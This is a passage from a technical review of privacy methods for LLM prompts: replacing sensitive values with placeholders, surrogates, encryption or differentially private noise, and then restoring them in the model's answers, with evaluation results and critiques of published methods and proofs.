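2. Type annotation labels each sensitive span in the prompt ρ with its type. The number 53 is an age in "My age is 53 years" and a street number in "53 Broadway Street".
3. Sanitisation uses K and the labels to produce the sanitised prompt ρ̂.
4. Desanitisation uses K to reverse the replacements in the model's answer.

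Each replacement must have the same type as the original, so a name becomes a name and an age becomes an age.

The privacy definition uses a game, as definitions in cryptography often do. An adversary writes two prompts, ρ₀ and ρ₁. The sanitiser picks one at random and returns a sanitised version, and the adversary guesses which prompt was picked. The adversary's advantage is 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an adversary who is always right.

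An adversary could win the game every time by submitting two obviously different prompts, such as a letter and a recipe. The game therefore needs a leakage function L, which defines everything the scheme may reveal about a prompt, and it accepts only pairs with L(ρ₀) = L(ρ₁). For deletion, L(ρ) is the text with the sensitive words blanked out. For encryption, it may also include the length of each hidden value. It must also include which values repeat, because every mention of a name such as Marta becomes the same false name.

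In this game, the adversary may submit Marta's letter and a copy with another woman's name. If the encryption is sound, the adversary can do no better than guess which of the two was encrypted. The copy cannot change "neurologist" to "dentist", because that word is part of the leakage. The guarantee therefore does not cover what a reader can infer from "neurologist". It also assumes a perfect type annotator, so it does not cover names that the annotator misses.

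Preempt adds noise to numbers such as ages and salaries. For these numbers, the theorem bounds the adversary's advantage by e^(lε) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between the paired numbers. Since e^(lε) is never below 1 and no advantage can exceed 1, the bound holds for every adversary and so guarantees no privacy. The noise still has its own differential-privacy guarantee, which the theorem does not strengthen.

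### When replacement is harmless

Replacing a sensitive value does not harm the answer if the right answer does not depend on the exact value. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call such prompts invariant. The model's answer to the sanitised prompt is then the original answer with stand-ins in it, so putting the real values back recovers the original. Translation is their main example, because a sentence about Marta Lindqvist and the same sentence about Anna Berg should have the same French translation apart from the name. Marta's request for a letter does not depend on her exact name or employer, but the answer to her question about pay does depend on her salary.

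The translation test used 50 sentences in each language pair. The table gives GPT-4o's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 1. Preempt encrypted the names and amounts and added noise to the ages.

| Hidden value | German, original | German, sanitised | French, original | French, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.432 | 0.419 |
| Ages | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
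| Amounts of money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.279 |

The losses are small, and with Gemini 1.5 the sanitised text scored higher in five of the six comparisons. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to chance. Changing a value can still affect the rest of the translation. When the noise changed a child's age from 9 to 11, one translation model rearranged the German sentence, but when the age became 12 it kept the same structure.

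GPT-4o also answered questions about story summaries in which Preempt had encrypted the characters' names. With the names restored, its answers had a similarity of 0.934 to its answers on the original text, compared with about 0.15 for unrelated answers. Answers to questions about company accounts depend on the figures, and their median error was 4 per cent with noise at ε = 1 and 40 per cent at ε = 0.1.

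The format of the stand-in also affects accuracy. GPT-4 took a test of 31 questions that each asked it to find a fact in a text. It answered all of them correctly when the stand-ins came from format-preserving encryption, 24 when they had the wrong length, and 22 when they were random strings from ordinary encryption.

These scores are weak evidence of how much Preempt hides in ordinary prompts. It has no rule for places, organisations or email addresses, so "Corran Shipyard" would reach the provider. When Elmahallawy and colleagues ran it on 664 user requests, 63.8 per cent of the personal values remained readable, compared with 27.0 per cent for their own method.

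### Do surrogates improve the answer?

The evidence conflicts on whether surrogates work better than placeholders. Jathanna found that protected queries were 94.85 per cent similar to the originals with surrogates, compared with 81.59 per cent with placeholders. In *BodhiPromptShield*, surrogates (called "dummy values") cut an AI agent's helpfulness from 2.42 to 1.69 out of 3, while placeholders kept it between 2.10 and 2.25.

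Jathanna uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, to compare the user's query with its protected version. The score does not involve a model's answer, and Jathanna leaves the quality of answers to future work. Surrogates score well because a false name resembles a real name more than a bracketed label does. But "epilepsy" also resembles "multiple sclerosis", so the score barely falls when one replaces the other, even though the swap would spoil Marta's letter. The surrogates and placeholders also came from different detectors. Presidio, which was used for the placeholders, marked all kinds of dates, while SurrogateShield looked for dates of birth, and this probably lowered the placeholders' score further.

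*BodhiPromptShield* measures helpfulness, which is closer to what a user wants. In 200 tasks, an agent read the protected record of the task and wrote the final action, such as a message, and a judge model rated how helpful it was. The dummy values came from the imitation of Casper, and the paper attributes the lower helpfulness with dummy values to the agent acting on false information. The placeholder and dummy-value conditions also used different detectors, but removing too much text is unlikely to explain the gap, because the learned detector removed far more harmless text than the imitation of Casper and its placeholders still scored 2.21.

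Missing restoration may partly explain the score of 1.69 for dummy values. Only 2.1 per cent of exact identifiers appeared in the final actions with dummy values, which suggests that the judge read those actions with the false values still in place. A message that would look like a draft if addressed to [PERSON_1] looks like a mistake when addressed to an invented person. Restoring the names would probably have raised the score, but it would not have corrected decisions that the agent based on false facts.

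Both results can therefore be right, because surrogates make a text read naturally but make its facts false. The claim about natural text has an exception, though. Elmahallawy and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their surrogates raised it to 1.20 times that of the original prompts, while the placeholder tool Rescriber left it unchanged because its labels are so predictable. No one has yet compared restored answers using the same detector for both kinds of replacement. Until then, the agent result deserves more weight than text similarity for any task in which the model acts on the values.

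### Replacements chosen for one task

If the user wants only a label, such as a text's topic or mood, the replacement does not have to be true or even of the same type as the original. *Anti-adversarial Learning* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PromptObfus, which looks for words that hide the original but leave the label unchanged. In the paper's example, "John was thrilled" appears in a sentence about a call from a clinic. Replacing "John" with "He" and the clinic with a school leaves the mood happy.

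PromptObfus masks the names it detects along with a share k of the rarest words, which are more likely to identify someone. A small local language model proposes replacements for each gap, and the program discards those too close in meaning to the original. A second local model then imitates the remote model's task. For each candidate w, the program computes the gradient of that model's error with respect to the altered prompt, which measures how strongly small changes in the prompt would affect the result. It keeps the candidate with the smallest gradient,

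w* = arg min ‖∂L/∂x′‖,

where L is the error and x′ is the prompt with w in the gap, and then moves on to the next gap.

Li and colleagues tested this on 400 counselling dialogues written by GPT-4. The table shows how often the remote model correctly answered questions about the dialogues and how often an attacker could infer the patient's occupation.

| Method | Correct answers | Occupation inferred |
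|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.9% | 60.3% |
| Presidio | 96.9% | 55.0% |
| PromptObfus, k = 0.1 | 96.0% | 45.8% |
| PromptObfus, k = 0.3 | 90.5% | 17.3% |

Changing ordinary words protects the occupation far better than hiding names alone, but it lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. Choosing the words carefully matters less in easier tasks. On news articles sorted by topic, PromptObfus at k = 0.3 and random replacement both reached 83.75 per cent accuracy. Marta also cannot use the method to write her letter. If it changed "neurologist" to "friend", a classifier might still file the letter under shift requests, but the letter would not make sense to her manager.

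### Matching the replacement to the value and the task

| Value | Task | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detail the request does not need | Any | Deletion |
| Name | Letter or summary | Numbered placeholder |
| Name | Translation, or other text where grammar matters | Surrogate of the same gender |
| Name or address | Agent that acts on it | Placeholder, with the real value restored only for the final action |
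| Card, account or phone number | Copying or looking up | Format-preserving encryption with a session key |
| Card number | Form that checks validity | Surrogate with a correct check digit |
| Several dates | Order or intervals matter | One secret shift for all dates, including today's |
| Salary or age | Advice or a rough calculation | Generalisation to a range, or noise |
| Salary or age | Exact calculation | Placeholder, with the sum done on the user's machine |
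| Employer or job | Advice that depends on the kind of work | Generalisation |
| Illness | Letter that only mentions it | Placeholder |
| Illness | Medical or workplace advice | Generalisation, never a different illness |
| Country or other value from a short list | Any task that does not depend on it | Placeholder |
| Any sensitive word | Sorting by topic or mood | Task-preserving replacement |
| Error code, product or university | Question about that very item | None: send the real value or use a local model |

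## Replacing words at random under differential privacy

Randomised response, described earlier, is as likely to replace Marta's "multiple sclerosis" with "hay fever" as with "epilepsy", because ordinary differential privacy treats all wrong values alike. Metric differential privacy favours values close to the original, so the text keeps more of its meaning, but the provider learns roughly what the original was.

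### A bound that weakens with distance

A random procedure M satisfies ε-metric differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O],

where d(x,x′) is the distance between the inputs. For numbers, the distance is the difference. At ε = 1, the bound for ages 46 and 47 is e, or about 2.7, but for 46 and 56 it is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues defend this by arguing that whether someone is young or middle-aged is less sensitive than their exact age. That is often true, but a job applicant who fears age discrimination wants to hide exactly this. To hold all ages within ten years of each other to a ratio of e, the user has to set ε to 0.1.

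For words, the distance comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. "Neurologist" lies near "cardiologist" and far from "bricklayer", so the noise can hide which specialist Marta sees but may not hide that she sees a doctor. The same ε gives different protection for ages and words because their distances have different units. If two words lie 6 apart, ε = 1 allows a ratio of e⁶, about 400.

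### Noise on ages and salaries

Preempt replaces a number x by giving every number i in a fixed range the weight

e^(−ε|x−i|/2)

and drawing one at random in proportion to the weights. For an age of 50 and ε = 1, the weight is 1 for 50 itself, 0.61 for 49 and 51, and 0.37 for 48 and 52. All the weights add up to about 4.08, so the program returns 50 in 24 per cent of draws and 48 in 9 per cent.

The table gives the results for an age of 50 in Preempt's range of 10 to 99. Preempt divides a prompt's total budget equally among its noisy numbers, so with a budget of 1, the rows correspond to prompts with one, two and ten noisy numbers.

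| ε for the age | Exactly 50 | Within two years | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 72% | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 12% | 47% | 4.0 years |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 13% | 15 years |

(On an unlimited range, the exact age would appear 2.5 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1.)

The noise protects somewhat better than the definition requires. Half of ε allows for differences between the weights and half for differences between their totals, but the totals barely change in the middle of a wide range. So for ages 50 and 60 at ε = 1, the ratio is at most about e⁵, or 150, rather than the 22,000 the definition allows. Repetition undoes some of this protection because Preempt applies its budget to each prompt separately. If Marta gives her age in ten prompts, the average of the ten noisy ages will usually be within a year of the truth.

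The unit of distance matters as much as ε. At ε = 1, Marta's salary of £38,400 changes by about £2 on average if the program measures distance in pounds, which is too little to hide it, and by about £2,000 if it measures in thousands of pounds. In their conference slides, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show a salary of $500,000 becoming $485,000. A change that large would almost never happen at ε = 1 with distance measured in dollars, so the example needs a larger unit or a much smaller ε.

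Adding noise to related numbers separately can also make them contradict each other. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who states a monthly salary of $1,000 and an annual salary of $12,000. Independent noise would make these figures inconsistent and give the provider two noisy readings of the same salary. Preempt can instead add noise to the monthly figure and multiply the result by twelve. This uses no extra privacy budget because the annual figure is calculated from the noisy monthly figure, not the original. But someone has to specify the link, or Preempt will treat the figures as unrelated.

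The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On questions about company accounts, the median error fell from 7.8 per cent at ε = 0.5 to 2.4 per cent at ε = 2. Translations of sentences containing ages improved only slightly as ε rose from 0.5 to 10, since a translation rarely depends on the exact age. Preempt keeps no record of the noise it adds, so advice about a pension will still refer to the noisy age and salary after restoration.

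Rounding is simpler, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its protection is hard to quantify. Giving a salary as £35,000 to £40,000 reveals for certain that it lies in that range, whereas any salary could have produced a given noisy figure.

### A usable bound for Preempt

Preempt's theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound of e^(lε) is never below 1. Here, l is the largest difference between paired numbers. The slides for the 2026 NDSS security conference repeat the bound.

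The error is in the proof, not the noise. The proof replaces a probability with 1, its largest possible value, which gives an upper bound of ½ + e^(lε)/2 on the chance of a correct guess. This bound is never below 1 either. An earlier step relies on the chance of guessing correctly when the program sanitised one prompt being at most e^(lε) times the chance when it sanitised the other. This is false for an adversary who always answers "the first prompt", because that answer is always right when the program sanitised the first prompt and always wrong when it sanitised the second.

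A useful bound follows directly from the definition. Let p be the probability that the adversary answers "first" when the program sanitised the first prompt, and r the probability of the same answer when it sanitised the second. The advantage is p − r. With a = lε, metric differential privacy requires

p ≤ e^a · r and 1 − r ≤ e^a · (1 − p),

and together these give

p − r ≤ (e^a − 1)/(e^a + 1).

For two ages one year apart at ε = 1, the advantage is at most 0.46, so the adversary guesses correctly at most 73 per cent of the time. For ages ten years apart, the limit is 0.9999, which guarantees almost no protection. Both limits omit a negligible term for the encrypted values. The bound also holds for prompts with several noisy numbers, because dividing the privacy budget among them keeps the total exponent at or below lε.

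### Replacing a word with a nearby word

An early method of replacing words adds noise to the embedding:

1. The program looks up the word's embedding, a list of n numbers.
2. It draws noise with a random direction and a random length, which averages n/ε.
3. It adds the noise to the embedding and outputs the vocabulary word nearest to the result.

Embeddings often have 300 numbers, so at ε = 1 the noise has an average length of 300. This is usually far greater than the distance between words, so the replacement is nearly random. Sensible replacements need a much larger ε. However, Harel, Gilboa and Pinter (2025) point out in *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* that a large ε can make the original word easy to recover.

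SanText, from 2021, draws a replacement from the whole vocabulary without using a noisy embedding, giving each word a weight of e^(−ε·distance/2). Preempt uses the same formula for ages, but the number of distant alternatives is much larger for a word than for an age. Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 other words, all at a distance of 6 from the original. At ε = 1, each has a weight of only 0.05, but their combined weight is about 1,500, compared with 1 for the original, so almost every draw would produce an unrelated word.

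CusText, from 2023, draws replacements only from a short list of the most similar words. This preserves more meaning, but the list includes the original word, which is the most likely to be drawn because it is the most similar. Raising ε makes the original even more likely to be drawn.

### Methods that adapt to the word or its context

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DYNTEXT*, vary the length of the list. They count the words within a set distance of the original and use a shorter list where there are many. Rare words, which are often names, have few close neighbours and get a longer list. Because the length of the list could reveal the word, the program adds noise to the count before choosing the length. The list still always includes the original.

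*Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (Harel, Elboher and Pinter, 2024) presents the first version of STENCIL, which averages the embeddings of a word and its neighbours, then outputs the word nearest that average, excluding the original. In one example, "no apparent joy" becomes "No evident joyful". This version uses no randomness, so it has no differential-privacy guarantee.

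The 2025 version adds random noise to the average. A word k places away gets a weight of e^(−k²/2σ²), where σ sets how far the averaging reaches. At σ = 0.75 and with a window centred on the original word, that word makes up about 53 per cent of the average and each adjacent word 22 per cent. Harel and colleagues prove that, for two texts x and x′ of equal length,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(2ε·Σd(xⱼ,x′ⱼ)) · Pr[M(x′) = y],

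where the sum adds the straight-line distances between the words at each position j. The factor of 2 is needed only near the ends of the text, where each word has fewer neighbours and so counts for more in their averages.

They also claim the result for cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, but their proof does not support this. They show that cosine distance is never larger than straight-line distance for embeddings of length 1, then use the inequality in the opposite direction. For two words a straight-line distance of 0.5 apart, the proved limit on the ratio is e^ε, while the limit they claim for cosine distance is e^(ε/4), which is tighter and unproved.

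Other methods give sensitive words a smaller budget than ordinary ones. In *NERaseText*, Melo, Miranda and colleagues use a named-entity recogniser to identify sensitive words, and report results comparable to those of an existing method. *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rap-LI, which sorts words into three groups. Names and other personal details are high risk, words such as "the" are low risk and stay unchanged, and the rest are medium risk. The user can correct these labels before the program sends anything. Ten study participants took an average of 18 seconds per prompt to do this.

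For high-risk words, Rap-LI also reverses the similarity scores, so the least similar word on the list becomes the most likely replacement. The table shows the effect for a list of 20 words with scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, each word weighted by e^(ε·score/2).

| ε | Original kept, normal scores | Original kept, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 19% | 0.35% |

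With reversed scores, a larger ε leaves fewer names readable but still means weaker privacy, because a name that has disappeared from the text can still be easy to infer. At ε = 8, the program is much more likely to pick words at the far end of the list, so an attacker who knows the lists can work backwards from the replacement to the original name. Counting the names that remain does not detect this leak.

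### What random replacement does to the answer

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on sorting news articles by topic and summarising chat conversations. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the remote model and set ε = 1. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Method | Topic accuracy | Summary ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 84.9% | 38.2 |
| Rap-LI | 82.7% | 23.7 |
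| CusText+ | 81.4% | 27.7 |
| SanText+ | 69.1% | 12.1 |
| InferDPT's replacement step | 64.9% | 10.5 |
| Noise, then nearest word | 57.2% | 12.9 |

(The plus signs mark versions that can leave some ordinary words unchanged. The table shows InferDPT without the local model that it uses to repair the answer.)

Rap-LI keeps 97 per cent of the original accuracy on topics but only 62 per cent of the ROUGE-1 score on summaries. A text's topic can still be clear after many words are replaced, but a summary also needs details such as who did what. ROUGE-1 somewhat exaggerates the loss because it penalises any changed word, even if the meaning is similar. The comparison favours Rap-LI because its "ε = 1" is the smallest budget it gives any word, while the average over a sentence was 4.13. For the summaries, it also left about 70 per cent of medium-risk words unchanged.

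In a medical example from the same paper, an older method at ε = 0.1 changed a patient "diagnosed with Type 2 diabetes" to one "incarcerated with Structure 17 obesity". Rap-LI's version reads better, but it changes the diabetes to "Gender 38 physiology" and the drug metformin to phenformin, a related drug that most countries have withdrawn as unsafe. Advice about phenformin could be dangerous to someone who takes metformin.

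Word-by-word noise can also replace the same word with a different one each time it appears. In *NOIR*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026) identify this inconsistency in earlier methods and warn that even small changes to a prompt can badly damage the code a model writes. If a prompt mentions a variable called "salary" twice and the program changes it to "wage" once and "income" once, the model may treat them as separate variables.

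### Where the 71.74 per cent leak came from

Liu and colleagues report that up to 71.74 per cent of sensitive information leaked even at ε = 0.1. The figure is for CusText+ on one collection of 4,119 documents, with about seven personal details in each. They ran a named-entity recogniser on each document before and after sanitisation and measured the share of the original personal details that it found again. This attack only looks for details that are still readable, without guessing any.

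Random sampling cannot explain such a high rate, because with 20 candidates and ε = 0.1 it would keep a word only about 5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues trace much of the leak to CusText+ splitting text only at spaces, so a name at the start of a paragraph can stay attached to the line breaks before it. The combination is not in the vocabulary, and CusText+ leaves unknown words unchanged.

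Their other measurements support this explanation. At ε = 0.1, the token error rate, which measures how much the text changed, was only 12 per cent on these documents, compared with 53 per cent on news articles. At ε = 1, which should change fewer words, the rate on these documents rose to 26 per cent. So ε had little control over how much of these documents CusText+ changed.

These leaks are also worse than a name surviving by chance. If the program happens to keep "Jane", the provider cannot be sure whether Jane is the original name or a replacement. But the program could never have chosen "Jane" with line breaks attached as a replacement, so a provider that sees this combination can be certain that the name is original.

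The 71.74 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that CusText+ can fail on formatted documents, but weak evidence about differential privacy at ε = 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that Rap-LI improved protection of personal details over CusText+ by 67 per cent on this collection, but by 32 per cent on the news articles. Part of the larger gain probably comes from splitting the text properly.

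### What a word-level guarantee does not cover

Because budgets add up across words, ten words at ε = 1 allow a ratio of e^10 for the whole text. Rap-LI's bound for whole sentences grows the same way. At its strictest setting, the average budget was 3.64 per word, so the bound for two sentences that differ in ten protected words is e^36.4, or more than 6 quadrillion. Keeping the total at 1 would leave each of the ten words a budget of 0.1, which would make the replacements close to random.

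The more sensitive words a document contains, the more likely it is that random replacement leaves at least one unchanged, just as a detector is more likely to miss one. If the program keeps each of ten sensitive words 5 per cent of the time, at least one remains in 40 per cent of cases. Each remaining word is deniable by itself, because it could be a random replacement, but the provider may be able to tell from the rest of the text which words fit.

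Short candidate lists narrow the guarantee further, because Liu and colleagues' definition compares only words that share the same list. If "epilepsy" is on the list for "multiple sclerosis" but not for "influenza", a provider who sees "epilepsy" knows that the original word was not "influenza", however small ε is. A short list of similar illnesses makes the letter more useful but reveals what kind of illness Marta has.

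Some names may get little or no noise. Harel and colleagues skip common words such as "the" and any word missing from their vocabulary, which can include unusual surnames. Rap-LI depends on its recogniser to find names, so it may treat a missed name as an ordinary word and give it weaker protection.

Even the replacement words can reveal sensitive information. If the program changes "multiple sclerosis" to "epilepsy" and "neurologist" to "neurosurgeon", both still suggest a disorder of the nervous system. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could infer 79 per cent of personal attributes, such as age and occupation, from original online comments, and 46 per cent from comments processed with Rap-LI at its strictest setting. A guarantee for the whole text has to limit what all the words reveal together. DP-Fusion attempts this by controlling how a language model rewrites the passage.

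## Putting the original values back into the answer

Marta's machine can turn placeholders, surrogates and encrypted values back into the exact originals by looking each one up in the mapping table or decrypting it with a key. A noisy age or salary stays in the answer unless the program recorded the original.

### Table lookup and decryption

With a mapping table, the program searches the answer for every stand-in it issued, replaces each one with the recorded value, and leaves the rest as the model wrote it. But the table contains exactly the words Marta wants to hide, and it grows with every new value. pii-roundtrip keeps its table encrypted. Elmahallawy and colleagues erase theirs when the session ends, which limits what a thief could take but prevents anyone from restoring the original values in an old answer.

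With decryption, the program stores only a key, which stays the same size however many prompts Marta sends. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues chose this method for Preempt partly because keeping a table of personal data after a session could conflict with laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. The key also lets Marta restore old answers in any order. But anyone who obtains both her permanent key and the provider's logs can decrypt every encrypted value she has sent, so the key needs as much protection as a table.

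Finding the values in the answer is harder with a key, because the program has no list of stand-ins to search for. Instead, it runs its recogniser on the answer and decrypts whatever the recogniser marks. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that the recogniser missed unusual encrypted names, such as "Gheorghe Adamaène". It also sometimes marked only part of a number, such as 121.4 in 121.445, and a shortened number decrypts to an unrelated one. In their translation test, they avoided these problems by looking up the names and amounts instead of running the recogniser again. The small losses in that test therefore reflect the changes to the prompt but exclude most of the errors that decryption would add.

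### Values the model introduced itself

Suppose the model adds the number of an employment helpline to its answer. Preempt's recogniser marks it as a phone number, and the program decrypts it even though it was never encrypted. The result is a different number, which may belong to a stranger, and Marta has no way to notice the change.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest also giving the program the original prompt, so that it restores only values that appeared there. The program can decrypt the helpline number, find that the result is not in Marta's letter, and leave the number unchanged. This check is very reliable for long numbers, because it fails only if the model's own number happens to equal the encrypted form of one of Marta's. But her machine then has to keep the original letter until the answer arrives, which loses much of the advantage over a table.

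The check also rejects correct values that the model calculated. In an example from Elmahallawy and colleagues, the program shifts all dates back by 3,328 days, so a clinic visit on 30 July 2026 becomes 19 June 2017. If the model gives a date thirty days later, 19 July 2017, reversing the shift produces the correct date, 29 August 2026. The check would block that date because it is not in the original prompt. Without the check, though, the program would also add about nine years to dates that came from the model's training data, such as the date of a law.

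Separate encryption cannot restore calculated dates. In the same example, decrypting 19 July 2017 gives 30 September 1973. In 97 test conversations, a shift restored 97.9 per cent of calculated dates correctly, while separate encryption restored none.

### How stand-ins go wrong

Models sometimes alter placeholders. In Beskorovainyi's tests, they dropped a bracket, as in "ORG_1]", or added a word, as in "[YOUR_ADDRESS_1]". A program that looks only for the exact placeholder leaves these altered versions in the answer.

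A model can also refer to the person or thing in other words instead of using the stand-in. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, point out that table lookup then fails even though the meaning is the same. If the model shortens the stand-in "Tarve Docks" to "the docks", the table has no entry for it, and adding one could alter ordinary mentions of docks in Marta's letter to a shipyard. Restoring the original name then takes a language model that understands the sentence.

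An answer need not repeat everything in the prompt, so a missing surrogate is not always a loss. Elmahallawy and colleagues found that three small models repeated between 42 and 80 per cent of the surrogates, and their program restored the original value for every repeated surrogate. In a larger test with one of these models, 38.2 per cent of the personal values appeared in the answers with protection and 38.4 per cent without it.

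Clear instructions can help the model repeat surrogates. In one test, Elmahallawy and colleagues told the model that the identifiers were synthetic and asked it to repeat them exactly. It repeated 52 of 137 surrogates, up from 31 with a plain instruction, and refused 16 of 40 requests, down from 22.

Models also invent placeholders, which no program can restore because they have no original value. In Beskorovainyi's final test, qwen3.5:9b wrote 85 placeholders in Russian answers and 21 in UK answers that the program had never issued, while gemma4:12b wrote none. In most of the saved examples, the model was replying to a Russian certificate and wrote [ORG_2] for an organisation that the certificate never mentions.

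Surrogates can match words that the model used for another reason. If Marta's false surname were "Day" and the program ignored capitals, her request for "day work" would become a request for "Lindqvist work". Matching capitals would prevent this, but it does not help when the surrogate is the name of a real organisation. Hide and Seek, another tool that Elmahallawy and colleagues tested, replaced Johns Hopkins University with MIT in the question about master's programmes. If the model had recommended a genuine MIT course, table lookup would have changed the university's name to Johns Hopkins.

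If two people share a stand-in, the program may restore the wrong name. The early version of pii-roundtrip that merged a landlord and a tenant could therefore name the wrong party in a contract. Preempt can have the same problem with unusual names. Any first name or surname missing from its lists takes the last place in the relevant list, so two people whose names are both missing get the same false name. The program cannot tell them apart with the key alone and has to remember which name it put in that place. This probably explains much of Preempt's poor result in Elmahallawy and colleagues' test of 4,589 names, where it reused false names 875 times and restored only 72.9 per cent of the names correctly.

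The restored name may need a different grammatical form from the original. In Russian, the name Kharitonov has different endings in "a letter from Kharitonov" and "a letter to Kharitonov." The placeholder [PERSON_1] has no ending, so the program has to work out the right form from the surrounding sentence.

### Strict and tolerant matching

The parser is the part of the program that recognises stand-ins in the answer. A strict parser accepts only the exact stand-ins the program issued, while a tolerant one also accepts altered versions of them.

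In Gu and colleagues' PromptGraph, the program restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the local table and it passes consistency checks against information stored with that entry. If the model rewrites, invents or omits a placeholder, the program does not try to guess what was intended. This prevents a made-up placeholder from being replaced with a real private value. Gu and colleagues do not specify the checks or report a restoration rate, so it is unclear how many useful restorations the rule prevents.

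A strict parser can fail to restore tags that a model has slightly altered. pii-guard uses XML-style tags that contain a type and a number. In one answer, gemma4:12b left out the closing slash in 29 tags, and pii-guard's strict parser restored none of them. Across two sets of documents, it missed 128 of 130 altered tags. A tolerant parser that matched the type and number restored all 130. But this perfect score was guaranteed, because Beskorovainyi's evaluator used the same pattern to count the tags and would not have counted any that were too damaged to match it.

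A parser can also be too tolerant. LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, recommends combining exact matching with fuzzy matching, which by default allows up to three single-character edits. One of its examples matches "Kaenu Reves" to "Keanu Reeves". Three edits may be reasonable for a long name but may be too many for a short one, since "Mark" is only two edits from "work". The rule would also be unsafe for numbered placeholders, because it could restore an invented [EMPLOYER_2] as Corran Shipyard.

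pii-roundtrip accepts changes in capitals and spacing, a missing bracket, and extra words before the label, but the type and number must match. This is a good compromise except for the extra words. [RECIPIENT_ADDRESS_1] could be an altered [ADDRESS_1], or a blank that the model invented for an address it did not have. In doubtful cases it is safer to leave the placeholder, because Marta will notice a bracketed label in her letter but may not notice a wrong address.

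### Round-trip tests in English and Russian

Beskorovainyi tested pii-roundtrip with two local models, qwen3.5:9b and gemma4:12b. Each model wrote a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 documents per language, for a total of 380 answers per model and language. To meet the thresholds, pii-roundtrip had to correctly restore at least 99 per cent of all placeholders in the answers and at least 99 per cent of name placeholders. A threshold counted as met only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was above it.

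| Language | Model | All placeholders restored | Names restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK English | qwen3.5:9b | 100% | 100% |
| UK English | gemma4:12b | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Russian | qwen3.5:9b | 98.86% | 94.58% |
| Russian | gemma4:12b | 98.97% | 94.74% |

UK English met both thresholds, with one failure in 760 answers. A manual check showed that this restoration was also correct and the evaluator had confused two people. The models altered 65 UK placeholders, and the program restored them all. In Russian, the result for all placeholders was too close to 99 per cent to tell whether it met the threshold, but the result for names clearly fell short. About a quarter of the Russian answers had at least one failure on a name.

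Beskorovainyi checked all 289 failures by hand:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form from pii-guard's inflection code | 188 | The plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov" |
| Wrong name in the mapping table | 82 | "Timofya" for "Timofey" |
| Temporary first name left in the answer | 11 | – |
| Correct restoration that the evaluator rejected | 8 | A typo in the source, restored exactly |

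The temporary names come from a workaround in pii-roundtrip. When it cannot inflect a first name, it inflects one it can handle with the same type of ending, then swaps the original back in. It failed to make the swap in 11 cases.

The UK result is good evidence that numbered placeholders can survive summaries and letters. However, the documents were synthetic, and Beskorovainyi warns that larger hosted models may treat placeholders differently. The restoration rate also doesn't count placeholders that a model leaves out, which matters for some tools. With pii-guard's own instructions, for example, qwen3.5:9b used no tags in 25 of 40 Russian answers.

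### How the evaluator hid wrong surnames

The evaluator for the previous version of pii-roundtrip missed errors because it compared the restored names with the mapping table rather than with the original document. If the table contained "Abramy" instead of "Abramov", the program restored the wrong name and the evaluator counted a success. It found no restoration failures in 1,520 answers, but when Beskorovainyi compared the table with the documents, 151 of the 1,097 Russian names in it were wrong.

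The earlier evaluators also accepted a plural as a valid form of a surname. The final evaluator requires every word of the original name to appear in a correct form. By this standard, the version that had seemed perfect restored only 93.8 to 95.0 per cent of Russian names. In the final test, the earlier evaluators would have given an overall Russian restoration rate of 99.8 to 99.9 per cent.

The final evaluator still misses some errors. It accepts some uses of wrongly stored names, and counting them all as failures lowers qwen3.5:9b's result for Russian names from 94.6 to 93.5 per cent. It also checks only that the right value appears somewhere in the answer, so a contract that swaps the landlord and the tenant could pass.

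### Testing restoration

The following procedure avoids these problems:

1. Choose documents like those the program will handle, and mark the sensitive values by hand. Include people with the same surname and names that are also ordinary words.
2. Run the intended tasks with the intended model and instructions, and save the answers before restoring them.
3. List the stand-ins in each saved answer and compare them with those the program issued. Count any that it never issued as **invented**. Read some answers by eye, because a script with the same pattern as the parser will overlook the same altered forms.
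4. Restore the answers and compare them with the original documents, not the mapping table. Count an issued stand-in as **lost** if it is still visible or if the program removed it without inserting a value.
5. Count a value as **wrongly restored** if it belongs to someone else, is in the wrong place or has the wrong grammatical form. Include words of the model's own that the program changed by mistake.
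6. Record separately any stand-in that the model left out although the answer needed it. This is a loss of utility that a better parser cannot fix.

Failures should be counted per answer as well as per stand-in, because they often cluster within an answer. In one of Beskorovainyi's early tests, 19 of 24 errors came from a single answer. A small test with no failures is also weak evidence of a high success rate. If n independent answers contain no failures, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 0.025^(1/n). This is about 91 per cent for 40 answers, and reaching 99 per cent takes 368.

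## Recovering meaning when the values cannot be looked up

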